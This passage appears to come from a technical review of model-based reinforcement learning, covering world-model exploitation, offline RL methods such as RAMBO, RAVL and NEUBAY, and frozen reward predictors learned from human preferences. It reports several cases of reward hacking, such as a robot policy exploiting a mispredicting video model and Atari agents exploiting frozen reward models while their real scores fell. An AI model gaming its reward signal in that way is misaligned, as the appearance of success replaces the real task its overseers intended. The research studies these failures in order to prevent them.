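World-VLA-Loop starts each task with roughly 50 successful attempts and 50 near misses, such as a gripper closing just beside a cup. It fine-tunes a video model on these attempts, together with a reward head that reads the model's latent state. The policy trains inside the model with GRPO, which compares groups of imagined attempts. The improved policy then runs on the real robot, its successes and failures join the dataset, and the next round begins. Each model stays fixed while a policy trains in it, so the method in effect uses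 a series of frozen models.

Liu and colleagues ran two rounds on a real robot arm, with 30 trials for each result.

| Policy | Placing a cup | Pushing a cube |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| Trained in the first model | 36.7% | 40.0% |
| Trained in the refitted model | 50.0% | 53.3% |

Both policies started from the same cloned policy, so the second gain does not come from longer policy training. That gain is modest, though. Across the two tasks, successes in 60 trials rose from 12 to 23, and then to 31 after refitting. Chance could explain the rise from 23 to 31, but is unlikely to explain the whole rise from 12 to 31. The refitted model also had more data in total. To find out whether data from the new policy matter most, Liu and colleagues would have needed a third model trained on an equal amount of extra data from the old policy.

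Liu and colleagues' clearest evidence for refitting comes from a failure in the cube task. In the first round, the policy learned to move in front of the cube instead of pushing it properly, because the model mispredicted the result of that movement. After they added the robot's attempts to the data, the new model handled such cases better and the next policy pushed more precisely. They call the failure reward hacking. Since they trace it to inaccurate predictions of the movement, it is at least partly model exploitation as defined above.

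The model needed near misses in its training data to be accurate. Without them, the share of imagined outcomes that matched reality fell from 92% to 60% and from 90% to 66% on two simulated tasks, and from 90% to 54% on a real one. A policy's own failures are a natural source of near misses. Training the reward head jointly with the video model also helped. Without the head, the shares on the same three tasks were 68%, 70% and 80%. The video model apparently learned from the reward labels to distinguish a grasp from a near miss.

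Refitting by fine-tuning on 100 attempts takes about four hours on eight GPUs, while one session of policy training takes 25 to 35 hours. Refitting is not always necessary. On six simulated tasks where the cloned policy succeeded 74–92% of the time, a single round raised success to 92–100%, leaving little room for a second model to improve it.

### RISE: large gains without refitting

*RISE* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a "self-improving" robot system, but its self-improving loop updates only the policy, so it does not belong to the same family. Yang and colleagues first build the world model from demonstrations and recorded attempts, including failures, and then use it as a simulator.

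The world model consists of a video model and a separate value model V that estimates progress on the task. For a short sequence of H actions, the advantage is the average estimated progress over the imagined frames minus the estimate for the current frame:

A = (1/H) · Σₖ V(ôₜ₊ₖ) − V(oₜ)

The policy takes the advantage as an extra input. During training, it learns which actions led to high advantages and which to low ones. On the robot, it receives the highest advantage as input so that it chooses high-advantage actions.

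RISE sorted bricks on a moving conveyor in 85% of attempts, packed a backpack in 85% and closed a box in 95%. RECAP, which trained on the same recorded data without imagined rollouts, reached 50%, 40% and 60%. In a separate test on the brick task, adding imagined actions to the recorded data raised success from 35% to 40%, and adding imagined frames as well raised it to 70%. These comparisons are good evidence for training in imagination, but Yang and colleagues did not compare a fixed simulator with a refitted one.

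RISE has other safeguards against a faulty model. Each imagined rollout lasts at most two action sequences, and the policy keeps training on recorded data. Success on the brick task was 5% when recorded data made up a tenth of the training mixture, 50% at six tenths and 30% at nine tenths. Yang and colleagues attribute the 5% result to the policy forgetting what it had learned. A policy that exploited errors in the model could produce the same result, and the success rates alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

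These results weaken the claim that a policy can improve substantially only if its model is continually refitted. But Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their model can generate physically implausible events in situations the data rarely cover.

### RAMBO: turn the model against the policy

A purely offline agent cannot collect corrections. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, proposed changing the model anyway, in the direction that hurts the policy. Write Ĵ(π, T̂) for the imagined return of a policy π in a model T̂, which here predicts both the next state and the reward. The objective is

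max over π of [ min over T̂ in M of Ĵ(π, T̂) ].

The policy is trained to maximise its worst-case return across a set of models M. This set contains every model whose predictions are within a limit ξ of the original fitted model's, measured by squared total variation distance averaged over the recorded data. Away from those data, the models in M can predict almost anything. If the true environment is in M, the worst-case return is a lower bound on the true return, like MOPO's penalised return, but it needs no separate estimate of uncertainty at each state and action.

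Searching the whole set is impractical, so RAMBO starts with an ordinary fitted model and alternates between updating the policy and updating the model. The model minimises

λ · (value of the current policy in the model) − mean over the data of ln T̂(s′, r | s, a).

The first term lowers the policy's imagined value, and the second is the usual loss for predicting recorded transitions. For each imagined step, the first term compares the value of the predicted outcome, r + γV(s′), with the average value of taking that action, and makes better-than-average outcomes less likely. The same kind of update trains a policy, but here it changes the model's predictions of the next state and reward, and it lowers value instead of raising it.

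The two-action example shows why this can work. The data keep the prediction for A near 1 but contain nothing to support the prediction of 3 for B. The adversarial term lowers B's prediction in proportion to how often the policy picks B. A Boltzmann policy with temperature 0.25 picks B over 99.9% of the time at first, half the time once the prediction has fallen to 1, and 2% of the time once it reaches 0. The term therefore keeps lowering the prediction until the policy rarely picks B, and then has little effect. MOPO, by contrast, needs a penalty large enough to match the error. The same process would lower the prediction even if B really were worth 3, so the agent would again miss a better action.

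Rigter and colleagues tested RAMBO on the same 12 types of D4RL dataset as MOPO and MOReL. It averaged 68.9, compared with 64.4 for MOReL and 57.9 for RAMBO without the adversarial updates. They picked the best of three settings for each dataset by running policies in the real environment. When they used an offline rule to choose instead, RAMBO's average fell to 65.5.

One of the three settings had no adversarial updates, and it worked best on some datasets. RAMBO also did poorly at steering a four-legged robot through mazes, averaging about 11 compared with 63 for IQL, which learns without a world model. Rigter and colleagues suggest that policies trained in a model may be too aggressive in mazes and hit the walls.

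### A policy that anticipates the model's response

RAMBO treats the model as fixed during each policy update, although the model will change in response. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this makes training unstable and often too cautious. Their method, ROMBRL, treats training as a Stackelberg game, in which the policy, as leader, moves first and takes into account the best response of the model, the follower.

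Let φ be the policy's weights, w the model's weights and w*(φ) the worst allowed model for that policy. The policy then follows the full derivative of the imagined return,

dĴ/dφ = ∂Ĵ/∂φ + (∂Ĵ/∂w) · (dw*/dφ).

An ordinary update uses only the first term. The second measures how the worst model would shift after a small change in the policy, and how much that shift would lower the policy's return. A policy change that raises return in the current model may no longer do so after the model shifts.

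Each allowed model's average KL divergence from the original fitted model, measured on the recorded data, must stay below a limit ε. RAMBO gives its data loss a constant weight, while ROMBRL adjusts the weight of this constraint during training. The second term needs second derivatives, which would take a great deal of computation for neural networks, so Chen and colleagues approximate them.

They tested policies in the normal simulators and again with random noise equal to 5% of each change in the robot's state. The table gives average scores over nine D4RL datasets.

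| Method | Model during policy training | Normal simulator | With noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROMBRL | Changes | 92.8 | 93.4 |
| RAMBO | Changes | 82.7 | 66.0 |
| MOBILE | Frozen | 95.9 | 85.3 |
| COMBO | Frozen | 89.3 | 72.2 |

In the normal simulator, MOBILE, which uses a frozen model and an uncertainty penalty, did slightly better than ROMBRL. ROMBRL's advantage appears only with noise, which suggests that its policies tolerate disturbances well. This does not mean that its model is more accurate, and adversarial updates do not aim for accuracy. Adaptation alone is not enough, since noise hurt RAMBO more than MOBILE. On one walker2d dataset, Chen and colleagues found that alternating updates like RAMBO's gave the lowest return and that the policy improved substantially only when it also anticipated changes in the constraint.

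They also trained controllers for a tokamak, a device that confines hot plasma for nuclear fusion. ROMBRL's average tracking error was 47.1, compared with 68.3 for the best alternative and 155.5 for MOBILE. The test environment was itself an ensemble of learned networks, because testing on a real tokamak was impractical.

### When learning makes the model worse

Some methods for agents that keep collecting data update the model to increase the policy's return, so the model and policy share one objective. Chen and colleagues warn that, without access to the real environment, a model updated only to raise imagined return can drift away from the true dynamics and mislead the policy.

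In the two-action example, such an update would raise the prediction for B from 3 to 4 and beyond. The policy would choose B even more often, which would strengthen the next update. The adversarial version slows down as the policy chooses B less often, but this one continues unless a data loss or a fixed limit stops it.

Refitting the world model just to improve its predictions can also cause reward errors if the reward head stays fixed. Suppose the head doubles one number in the latent state, so a value of 0.5 gives the correct reward of 1. After refitting, the world model might represent the same situation as 0.75, with its image decoder adjusted to match. Its predicted images would be just as good, but the unchanged reward head would now output 1.5. The head therefore has to keep learning whenever the latent representation changes, which requires labelled data. Dreamer 3 and World-VLA-Loop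 both train the world model and reward head together.

### Imagined reward in a maze

Imagined reward can be far too high even with new data and a reward head that keeps learning. Khassanov (2026), in *When the World Model Lies*, measured this overestimate in Dreamer 3 on AntMaze, a simulated maze in which a four-legged robot gets almost no reward until it reaches the goal. The table gives averages over five runs.

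| Steps of real experience | Imagined reward | Reward in the recorded data |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.10 | 0.002 |
| 300,000 | 0.80 | 0.012 |
| 500,000 | 1.50 | 0.030 |

At 500,000 steps, imagined reward was 50 times the recorded reward, and the agent's return in real tests was still below 0.05. In a version of the maze with frequent rewards, the gap between imagined and recorded reward stayed under 0.05, so sparse labels seem to be a large part of the problem. This is one small study by an independent researcher on one family of mazes, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how often.

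Refitting probably did not help because it corrects the reward head only at latent states the robot really produces. If the policy reaches the goal in imagination but gets stuck in the real maze, the new data contain no states like the imagined ones. The head learns to predict no reward for being stuck, but its predictions for the imagined states can remain too high. New data would still eventually correct the dynamics if they included the point where the real and imagined paths separate.

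Khassanov also reports an early warning sign, a fall in the KL divergence between the latent state the model predicts and the one it computes after receiving the next observation. The divergence fell about 50,000 steps before the gap appeared, and the two had a correlation of −0.91. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the divergence also falls when a model gets better at prediction, and two quantities that move steadily in opposite directions during training will correlate strongly whatever the cause. The ratio of imagined to recorded reward was already 50 at 100,000 steps, so the later growth was in the absolute gap.

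Khassanov proposes three remedies: a stronger dynamics loss when the divergence is low, a penalty where several reward heads disagree, and more frequent training on rare rewarded steps. The first would have no effect in standard Dreamer 3, because it applies only when the divergence is below 0.5, and Dreamer 3 switches the dynamics loss off below 1. Experiments have not yet confirmed the estimate that all three together would shrink the gap about 14-fold.

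## The case that model error is not the main problem

The methods described so far differ in how they handle errors in the learned model, but they all treat those errors as the main danger. In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) argue that on the standard benchmark most of the damage comes from the value function, and that uncertainty penalties repair it largely by accident. The value function keeps learning after the world model and reward head are frozen, so it can go wrong even if both are perfect.

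The argument starts from a gap between MOPO's theory and its practice. The guarantee applies to a policy that maximises its full penalised return in the model, but the working algorithm uses short rollouts and relies on the value function to estimate all later reward. If the value function is badly wrong, the algorithm may produce a policy that is far from the best penalised one and is not covered by the guarantee.

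### States that are never updated

Consider a chain of states numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, in which the agent can either stay or move right. Staying in state 0 earns 1 per step and everything else earns 0. With γ = 0.99, the best policy stays in state 0 and earns a return of 100. The recordings contain only state 0, the model is perfect, and each imagined rollout lasts two steps. Training then sees four kinds of transition:

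| Transition | Target for the value of the action |
|---|---|
| Stay in 0 | 1 + 0.99 · V(0) |
| Move from 0 to 1 | 0.99 · V(1) |
| Stay in 1 | 0.99 · V(1) |
| Move from 1 to 2 | 0.99 · V(2) |

A rollout can reach state 2 only on its last step, so the agent never tries an action there. Training uses V(2) as a target for state 1 but never updates V(2). The true value of state 2 is 0. If the value network outputs 200 for it, moving right looks worth 198 from state 1 and about 196 from state 0, so the agent leaves state 0 and earns nothing. Any output above about 102 has this effect, while an underestimate does no harm because the agent stays in state 0.

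Sims and colleagues call state 2 an edge-of-reach state, meaning that some policy can reach it on the final step of a rollout but none can reach it sooner. They prove that an error of ε in the value of such a state adds γᵏ⁻ᵗ · ε to the estimate at step t of a k-step rollout. With five steps and γ = 0.99, about 95% of the error carries into the estimate at the start of the rollout.

Neural networks can make the error grow without limit because they use the same weights to value similar states. Raising the value of state 1 tends to raise the value of state 2, which raises the target for state 1 again. If state 2's value were 5% higher than state 1's after every update, both values would grow by about 4% per round and pass 10 billion after roughly 460 rounds.

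Offline methods without a world model have long had a similar problem with actions missing from the data. A world model solves it for states in the middle of a rollout, because the agent can try any action there in imagination. But in states the agent reaches only at the end of a rollout, every action remains untried.

### A perfect model makes the methods fail

To test this explanation, Sims and colleagues replaced the learned model with the true simulator and left the rest of the training unchanged. The true model has no uncertainty, so every uncertainty penalty becomes zero. If model errors were the main problem, scores should have risen. The table gives D4RL scores for MOBILE, one of the best methods with a penalty, and for RAVL, the alternative Sims and colleagues propose.

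| Data and robot | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true model | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, halfcheetah | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| Mixed, halfcheetah | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
| Medium-expert, halfcheetah | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| Medium, hopper | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Mixed, hopper | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
| Medium-expert, hopper | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
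| Medium, walker2d | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Mixed, walker2d | 89.9 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| Medium-expert, walker2d | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |
| Average | 96.7 | 38.5 | 93.8 | 96.0 |

MOBILE's score collapsed on five of the nine datasets. The paper's phrase "complete failure" is too strong for the other four, including two halfcheetah datasets where the score barely changed. One possible reason is that hopper and walker2d episodes end when the robot falls, whereas halfcheetah episodes always run to full length, so a misled policy loses less reward there.

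They also ran MOPO on the medium-expert walker2d data, blending the learned model's predictions with the true ones in different proportions. MOPO's score fell as the share of true predictions rose, even though they tried penalty weights λ from 1 to 200.

The test is strong evidence that short rollouts can ruin training by themselves. But switching to the true model removes the model errors and the penalty together, so we can't tell from the result how much of the damage in an ordinary unpenalised run comes from short rollouts and how much from model errors. Two other experiments are relevant to this question.

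### Rewards too small to explain the explosion

When Sims and colleagues trained in a learned model without a penalty, value estimates rose past 10¹⁰. At γ = 0.99, a constant reward of r per step has a value of 100r, so exploited rewards could explain these estimates only if the model predicted rewards of about 10⁸ per step. The average rewards in the model were below 10 and no higher than under the true dynamics: 4.89 against 5.01 on medium halfcheetah data, 2.37 against 2.44 on mixed hopper data, and 3.96 in both cases on medium-expert walker2d data.

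This rules out exploited rewards as the cause of the explosion on those datasets, but not as a cause of smaller losses. It also provides little evidence about longer rollouts, in which model errors have more time to build up.

The second experiment used a simple task in which the agent moves around a plane. The model was again perfect, and rollouts lasted 10 steps instead of the full 30. The policy improved for about 25 epochs, then started heading toward places whose values had never been updated. By the end it moved toward an arbitrary edge-of-reach state regardless of the reward. When the researchers supplied the correct values only at edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4% of the states in training, the policy learned the task. This is direct evidence that incorrect values at those states caused the failure, though only in a toy problem.

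Overestimated values at edge-of-reach states could also explain why MOPO fell short of its guarantee on medium-expert hopper data, since they would have kept the optimiser from finding the best penalised policy.

### RAVL: pessimism about values

RAVL, short for Reach-Aware Value Learning, has no penalty for uncertain dynamics. It trains several value networks Q¹, Q², …, Qᴺ and uses the lowest of their estimates in every target:

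Qⁿ(s, a) ← r + γ · minᵢ Qⁱ(s′, a′),

where a′ is the action the current policy picks in the next state s′. The networks should agree on states they have trained on and disagree on edge-of-reach states, where nothing has corrected them. In the chain, if ten networks gave state 2 values between −50 and 200, the target would use −50 and the policy would stay in state 0. An extra term in the training objective keeps the networks from becoming too similar. If all ten overestimated state 2, though, taking the minimum would not help.

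RAVL borrows this rule from EDAC, which has no world model. EDAC trains on the behaviour policy's actions, so its networks tend to disagree about any action that policy would not have taken. RAVL's imagined data contain the current policy's actions, so its networks disagree mainly at unfamiliar states, which leaves the policy freer to depart from the recorded behaviour.

With learned models, RAVL averaged 77.3 over the 12 D4RL datasets, compared with 80.0 for MOBILE and 70.3 for a retuned MOPO. A method that ignores dynamics uncertainty can therefore nearly match the best penalised method. But EDAC averaged 76.0 without any model, so most of RAVL's score may depend little on the model, however accurate it is. RAVL's clearest gains over EDAC were on halfcheetah, where it scored 78.7 against EDAC's 65.9 on medium data and 74.9 against 61.3 on mixed data.

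Sims and colleagues also measured the correlation between MOPO's penalty and the disagreement among RAVL's value networks, which was 0.49, 0.43 and 0.27 on three datasets. These results fit their claim that penalties lower the value of edge-of-reach states by accident, but they are weak evidence for it, since both quantities would grow with distance from the data anyway.

The evidence is weakest for agents that learn from images. Sims and colleagues added RAVL's value networks to an offline version of DreamerV2, which simulates trajectories in a latent space. The average score rose from 35.5 to 37.6, a small gain relative to the variation between runs. They kept a penalty for uncertain dynamics in these experiments because it improved the results. They acknowledge that dynamics errors are a separate problem, and that the models in the main benchmark are unusually accurate.

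### NEUBAY: imagine for longer

Ni and colleagues accept that short rollouts cause overestimation but draw a different lesson from it. Their method NEUBAY, which grew out of the bandit agent described earlier, makes the imagined rollouts so long that the value estimate at the end hardly counts. After H imagined steps, the target for the first action is

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r_H + γᴴ · Q(final state and action).

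At γ = 0.99, the last term keeps 95% of its weight after 5 steps, 53% after 64, 8% after 256 and 0.6% after 512. The return estimate from a long rollout therefore depends less on the value function and more on the model's predicted rewards.

NEUBAY also replaces pessimism with a Bayesian objective. It treats an ensemble of models as a sample of the worlds that the data leave possible, and trains the policy to do well on average:

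max over π of [ average over models m of J(π, m) ].

RAMBO optimises for the worst model in its set. Each NEUBAY rollout uses one model throughout, whereas MOPO picks a network at random at every step. NEUBAY's policy is not given the identity of the model, so it uses a recurrent network to retain information from earlier states, actions and rewards.

The two-action example shows why memory matters. Suppose action A is worth 1 and action B is worth 0. Half the reward models predict 3 for B, the other half predict 0, and the agent makes 100 choices.

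| Policy | Average return across the models | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 100 | 100 |
| Always B | 150 | 0 |
| Try B once, then keep the better action | 199.5 | 99 |

Without memory, the best policy on average is to choose B every time, which is disastrous if B is worthless. With memory, the agent tries B once, sees that it is worthless and loses only one point. This works only if some of the models predict B's reward correctly. If they all predicted 3, the agent would never have practised in a world where B is a bad choice, and it could go on choosing B. A penalty based on disagreement between the models would also miss this error, because they would all agree.

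NEUBAY trains 128 networks, keeps the best 100 and freezes them before policy training. Ni and colleagues treat freezing as part of the method because the objective requires the set of possible worlds to stay the same while the policy learns.

### Controlling errors in long rollouts

Small prediction errors can build up over hundreds of steps, and NEUBAY limits them in two ways. First, each network normalises its internal features before predicting the change in state. This caps the expected change per step, so the predicted state can move away from its starting point only in proportion to the number of steps:

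distance after H steps ≤ H · √d · ‖W‖,

where d is the number of features and ‖W‖ is the size of the output weights. Ni and colleagues replayed recorded actions in models trained with and without this normalisation. Without it, errors exploded in 16 of 18 set-ups. With it, they did not. The cap keeps predictions from becoming absurdly large, but a prediction of reasonable size can still be wrong.

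Second, NEUBAY ends a rollout when the networks disagree more than they do anywhere in the recorded data. MOReL sets its boundary similarly but assigns a low reward beyond it, whereas NEUBAY stops and uses the value function's estimate. On most tasks with 1,000-step episodes, the 75th-percentile rollout length was between 64 and 512 steps.

Ni and colleagues then made the cutoff stricter by setting it at a lower percentile of the disagreement in the recorded data. NeoRL is a benchmark with similar robots but less varied recordings.

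| Cutoff, as a percentile of recorded disagreement | D4RL, 12 datasets | NeoRL, 9 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| 90th | 22.5 | 16.7 |
| 99th | 45.1 | 36.3 |
| 99.9th | 69.6 | 58.8 |
| Maximum | 80.1 | 64.7 |

The strictest cutoff did worst, even though it keeps only the predictions on which the networks agree most closely. If exploited model errors were the main problem, it should have done best. Rollouts at the 90th percentile lasted roughly one to ten steps, and scores fell to 5 or below on 16 datasets while value estimates rose far above the returns the policies earned. This is the best support from a second group for the edge-of-reach argument, and it comes from learned models instead of a perfect one. Longer rollouts also give the policy more varied experience, which could explain part of the improvement but not the inflated values.

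### Where NEUBAY wins and loses

NEUBAY had the best average score on 7 of 33 datasets, with a statistically significant lead on 3 of them. Its average on each benchmark was lower than that of the best pessimistic model-based method. In Adroit, a robot with 28 joints handles objects, and AntMaze is the maze task from the previous section.

| Benchmark | NEUBAY | Best pessimistic model-based method |
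|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze | 28.8 | 64.9 |

The results across datasets fit the bandit example. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 11 datasets from poor policies, and on 5 of 7 from better policies with fairly varied behaviour. On random walker2d data it scored 34.1, against 27.9 for the best earlier method. It was among the best on only 3 of 15 datasets from reasonably good policies with narrow behaviour, and it scored almost nothing in the largest mazes. Ni and colleagues chose two settings for each dataset by testing policies in the real environment, which is also how the rival methods were tuned.

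Adding a penalty to NEUBAY tests more directly whether pessimism is still useful when rollouts are long. On the D4RL locomotion data, a small penalty left the average almost unchanged, at 80.4, and the largest one lowered it to 57.4. But on the medium hopper data, a suitable penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. Long rollouts had not fixed some problem on that dataset, and model exploitation is an obvious possible cause. In AntMaze, even the smallest penalty cut the average on the four easier datasets from 43.2 to 5.0.

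Memory mattered less than the Bayesian argument suggests, at least for locomotion. An agent given only the current state averaged 75.8 on D4RL, slightly below NEUBAY, and 66.8 on NeoRL, slightly above it. But on the four AntMaze datasets, removing memory reduced the average from 43.2 to 1.3. NEUBAY also includes some caution in its value estimates. It has ten value networks and builds each target from the lower estimate of two picked at random, though Ni and colleagues found this played only a secondary role.

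### Agents the argument does not cover

The edge-of-reach problem requires rollouts that stop early and a value function that estimates the remaining return. The 2018 Doom agent had neither, because its imagined games ran until death or the time limit and CMA-ES compared total survival times. Its vanishing fireballs were therefore a genuine case of model exploitation. WMPO and World-VLA-Loop also score imagined attempts without a value function, so an untrained value estimate could not have caused World-VLA-Loop's policy to learn to move in front of the cube instead of pushing it.

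The true-dynamics test also reveals little about MOReL. MOReL's imagined rollouts last several hundred steps, and its optimiser, a natural policy gradient method, learns mainly from the rewards in them. In the hopper experiment without a boundary, the policy earned much more in the model than in the real environment. Both returns are sums of rewards, so the gap must have come from the model's errors about where the policy's actions led, not from an inflated value function. The test is therefore evidence against the usual explanation of MOPO and its short-rollout successors, but not of MOReL as Kidambi and colleagues ran it.

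MOReL's boundary may do more than guard against model error. Ni and colleagues point out that the HALT state stops bootstrapping in uncertain regions, because a rollout that ends there receives a fixed low value instead of an estimated one. In the chain, sending the agent to HALT at state 2 would fix the problem even though the model is accurate there.

Dreamer 4 uses a value head, so an accurate frozen model would not by itself rule out this kind of failure. Dreamer 4's behavioural prior makes the failure less likely by discouraging the unusual actions that lead to the edge. Agents that keep collecting data have another defence, because later rollouts can start from any overvalued state the policy reaches in the real environment.

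### Replies since 2025

Later work has not settled on a single cause. Kim and Sreenath blame accumulated model error in *In-Distribution Imagination for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They argue that a series of individually plausible steps can add up to an unrealistic rollout. In their halfcheetah model, the average error grew from about 0.03 to 0.14 over ten steps while ensemble disagreement hardly changed. Their method compares the last few imagined steps with segments of the recordings. If no segment is similar, it discards the newest step and ends the rollout.

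With 100 recorded episodes instead of 1,000, the method raised the halfcheetah score from about 67 to 88, close to the 93 it reached with the full data. The accepted rollouts averaged only 3.7 to 6.2 steps on the three robots, so short rollouts can work without a penalty for uncertain dynamics. But the learner also kept its policy close to the recorded behaviour, which limits overestimation. Discarding a step that leads to an unfamiliar state also prevents that state from serving as a value target, so the method may remove edge-of-reach states along with model errors, and either effect could explain its success.

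Park et al. (2026), in *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks*, also treat model exploitation as a real threat. To prevent it, they avoid unfamiliar actions by choosing among short action sequences sampled from a policy that imitates the data. They report the best results among offline model-based methods on difficult tasks with up to 100 million recorded transitions. These tasks are much harder to model than the D4RL robots.

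In *ADM-v2*, Lin, Xiao and colleagues (2026) accept that short rollouts distort the value function, so they use their model to simulate whole episodes instead. The model predicts several steps ahead directly from one state and a sequence of actions, so it feeds its own predicted states back in less often and accumulates less error. It achieved the best results on D4RL and NeoRL for full-length rollouts, while other dynamics models got worse as their errors accumulated.

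Lin and colleagues nevertheless kept an uncertainty penalty. According to Ni and colleagues, ADM-v2 benefited most from long rollouts when the penalty was strong, and very long rollouts could reduce performance when it was light. A full-length rollout has no early cutoff at which the value function could be inaccurate, so the remaining need for a penalty points to errors in the model itself.

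## Does freezing preserve what the reward head means?

Long rollouts like NEUBAY's make a policy depend less on its value function and more on predicted rewards, so errors in those rewards matter more. Freezing keeps the reward head's output for any given input the same throughout policy training, but it doesn't make that output correct for inputs unlike the labelled ones. Policy training moves the agent towards such inputs whenever the head predicts too high a reward for them.

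Whether a head has kept its meaning depends on how much of its output the labels determined in the first place. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained reward predictors on comparisons. A person watched two clips of one to two seconds each and picked the better one. If R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards of the clips, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

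P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

If the clips' total rewards differ by 2, the probability that a person prefers the higher-scoring clip is 88%. Adding 5 to the reward at every step doesn't change this probability, because both clips are equally long, so comparisons cannot determine where zero lies. They also determine the sizes of rewards only loosely, since a person who prefers 11 points to 10 gives the same answer as one who prefers 100 points to 10.

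In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) count a reward model as perfectly aligned if it matches the true reward after rescaling and adding a constant. These changes don't affect the ranking of policies when all episodes have the same length. If episodes can end early, a higher constant makes survival more attractive. Scale also matters when a method subtracts a penalty from the reward. In MOPO, halving every reward has the same effect as doubling the penalty weight λ.

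### Three ways to lose the meaning

A network f turns the history of observations and actions, x, into a latent state, and the reward head g maps that state to the predicted reward r̂ = g(f(x)). The predicted reward can lose its meaning through g, f or x.

Changing the head's weights g is harmless, and usually helpful, when the change comes from training on new labels. It does damage when the change comes from the policy's objective, or when training on something else makes the network lose its fit to earlier labels. Freezing the head prevents both kinds of damage, but it also prevents new labels from correcting the head's errors.

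The latent state can change while the reward head stays fixed, as in the earlier example of a refitted world model. Suppose the head computes r̂ = w · z from a latent state z, and further training turns z into Mz for some invertible matrix M. To give the same rewards as before, the head would need the weights wM⁻¹, but its weights are still w. If z holds a car's speed and its distance from a wall, and M swaps them, a head that rewarded speed now rewards distance from the wall. Fine-tuning would rarely swap two numbers completely, but it can partly mix them.

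The damage can be worse if the policy's objective also trains the encoder f. The objective's gradient then passes through the frozen head into the encoder's weights, and the easiest way to raise imagined return may be to encode every situation as one the head scores highly. Dreamer 4 keeps its prediction and reward losses on while its shared network trains, which works against this.

Ibarz and colleagues report the closest thing to an experiment on this problem. They shared weights between the policy and the reward model so that each could use what the other had learned about the images, but training became unstable. Copying weights from the policy to the reward model also destabilised training, so a shifting latent state may not be the whole explanation.

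The remaining way is for the policy to change x. Let e(x) = r̂(x) − r(x) be the head's error on a given input. When f and g are frozen, e(x) never changes for a given x. But the policy determines how often each x occurs, so it also determines the average error. In the two-action example from the first section, the error is 0 for action A and 3 for action B, so the average is 3p if the policy picks B with probability p. Policy training raises the average from near 0 to 3 without changing the head's prediction for either action.

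| Frozen networks | Can the head's weights change? | Can the latent state for the same history change? | Can the policy reach unlabelled inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reward head only | No | Yes | Yes |
| World model and reward head | No | No | Yes |

In practice, fixing the weights may not be enough even for the bottom row. The reward model of Ibarz and colleagues uses batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals using running averages over its inputs. If an engineer freezes the weights but lets the averages keep updating, the network's outputs will drift as the policy changes the inputs.

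### Reward predictors without new labels

Christiano and colleagues normally collected comparisons throughout training, choosing clips from the policy's latest behaviour. In one test they collected them only at the start, and the resulting reward predictors did poorly. In the Atari game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence.

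The early clips are probably the cause. The labels in this test came from a program with access to the true score, which rules out human error. An untrained Pong player loses nearly every rally, so its early clips contain many lost points and few won ones. A predictor can learn from them that losing a point is bad, but almost nothing about winning one. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to give feedback throughout training.

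Ibarz and colleagues tested a frozen reward model more directly, on nine Atari games. They first trained agents together with their reward models, using 6,800 comparisons per run, again mostly from a program with access to the game score. A person labeling 750 comparisons an hour would need about nine hours per run. They then froze the reward model from the best run in each game and trained a new agent against it from scratch for 50 million steps.

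A finished reward model should make learning easier, since the agent no longer has to cope with rewards that keep changing. But it did not lead to significantly better scores in any game. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse than agents whose reward models kept learning. Their predicted reward rose dramatically while their real scores fell. Ibarz and colleagues show the frozen results only as a chart, but these scores from the other agents give the scale:

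| Game | Human demonstrator | Agent trained on the true score | Agent whose reward model kept learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 71,023 | 106,000 | 35,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 4,640 | 3,000 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 42,500 | 52,000 |

This is the clearest evidence that a frozen reward predictor can fail by itself, because only the policy's choice of inputs can explain the failure. The agents played the real games, so there was no dynamics model to exploit. The reward model had its own network and took the game's images as input, so the policy couldn't alter its weights or its latent state. An overestimating value function couldn't explain the result either, because the total predicted reward the agents collected went up.

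The reward models' predictions generally tracked the true score well on the behaviour of the agents that had trained alongside them, especially when summed over 1,000 steps. The match was looser over 25 steps, and Ibarz and colleagues think this made some games exploitable. Suppose a reward model gives a point when the character approaches a jewel, slightly before it picks the jewel up. The total is right for a policy that always picks the jewel up, but a new policy can step towards the jewel and back repeatedly, collecting a point each time.

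Ibarz and colleagues found that when the reward model kept learning, predicted reward rose and scores dropped only temporarily. People could label the exploit as bad once it became common in the agent's play. The clips they labelled covered less than 1% of the agent's experience. The reward model stayed fixed for 100,000 steps between updates, so this agent, like the one in World-VLA-Loop, in effect trained against a series of frozen models.

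The experiment's curves of predicted and true reward come from only one run per game, and freezing did no comparable harm in the other six games. New labels also can't correct a labeller who wants the wrong thing, and a frozen head would preserve what that labeller taught it. In Pong and Breakout, human labellers cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes gain more reward by dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked deaths as bad, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive.

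### Low error on the data, high regret in use

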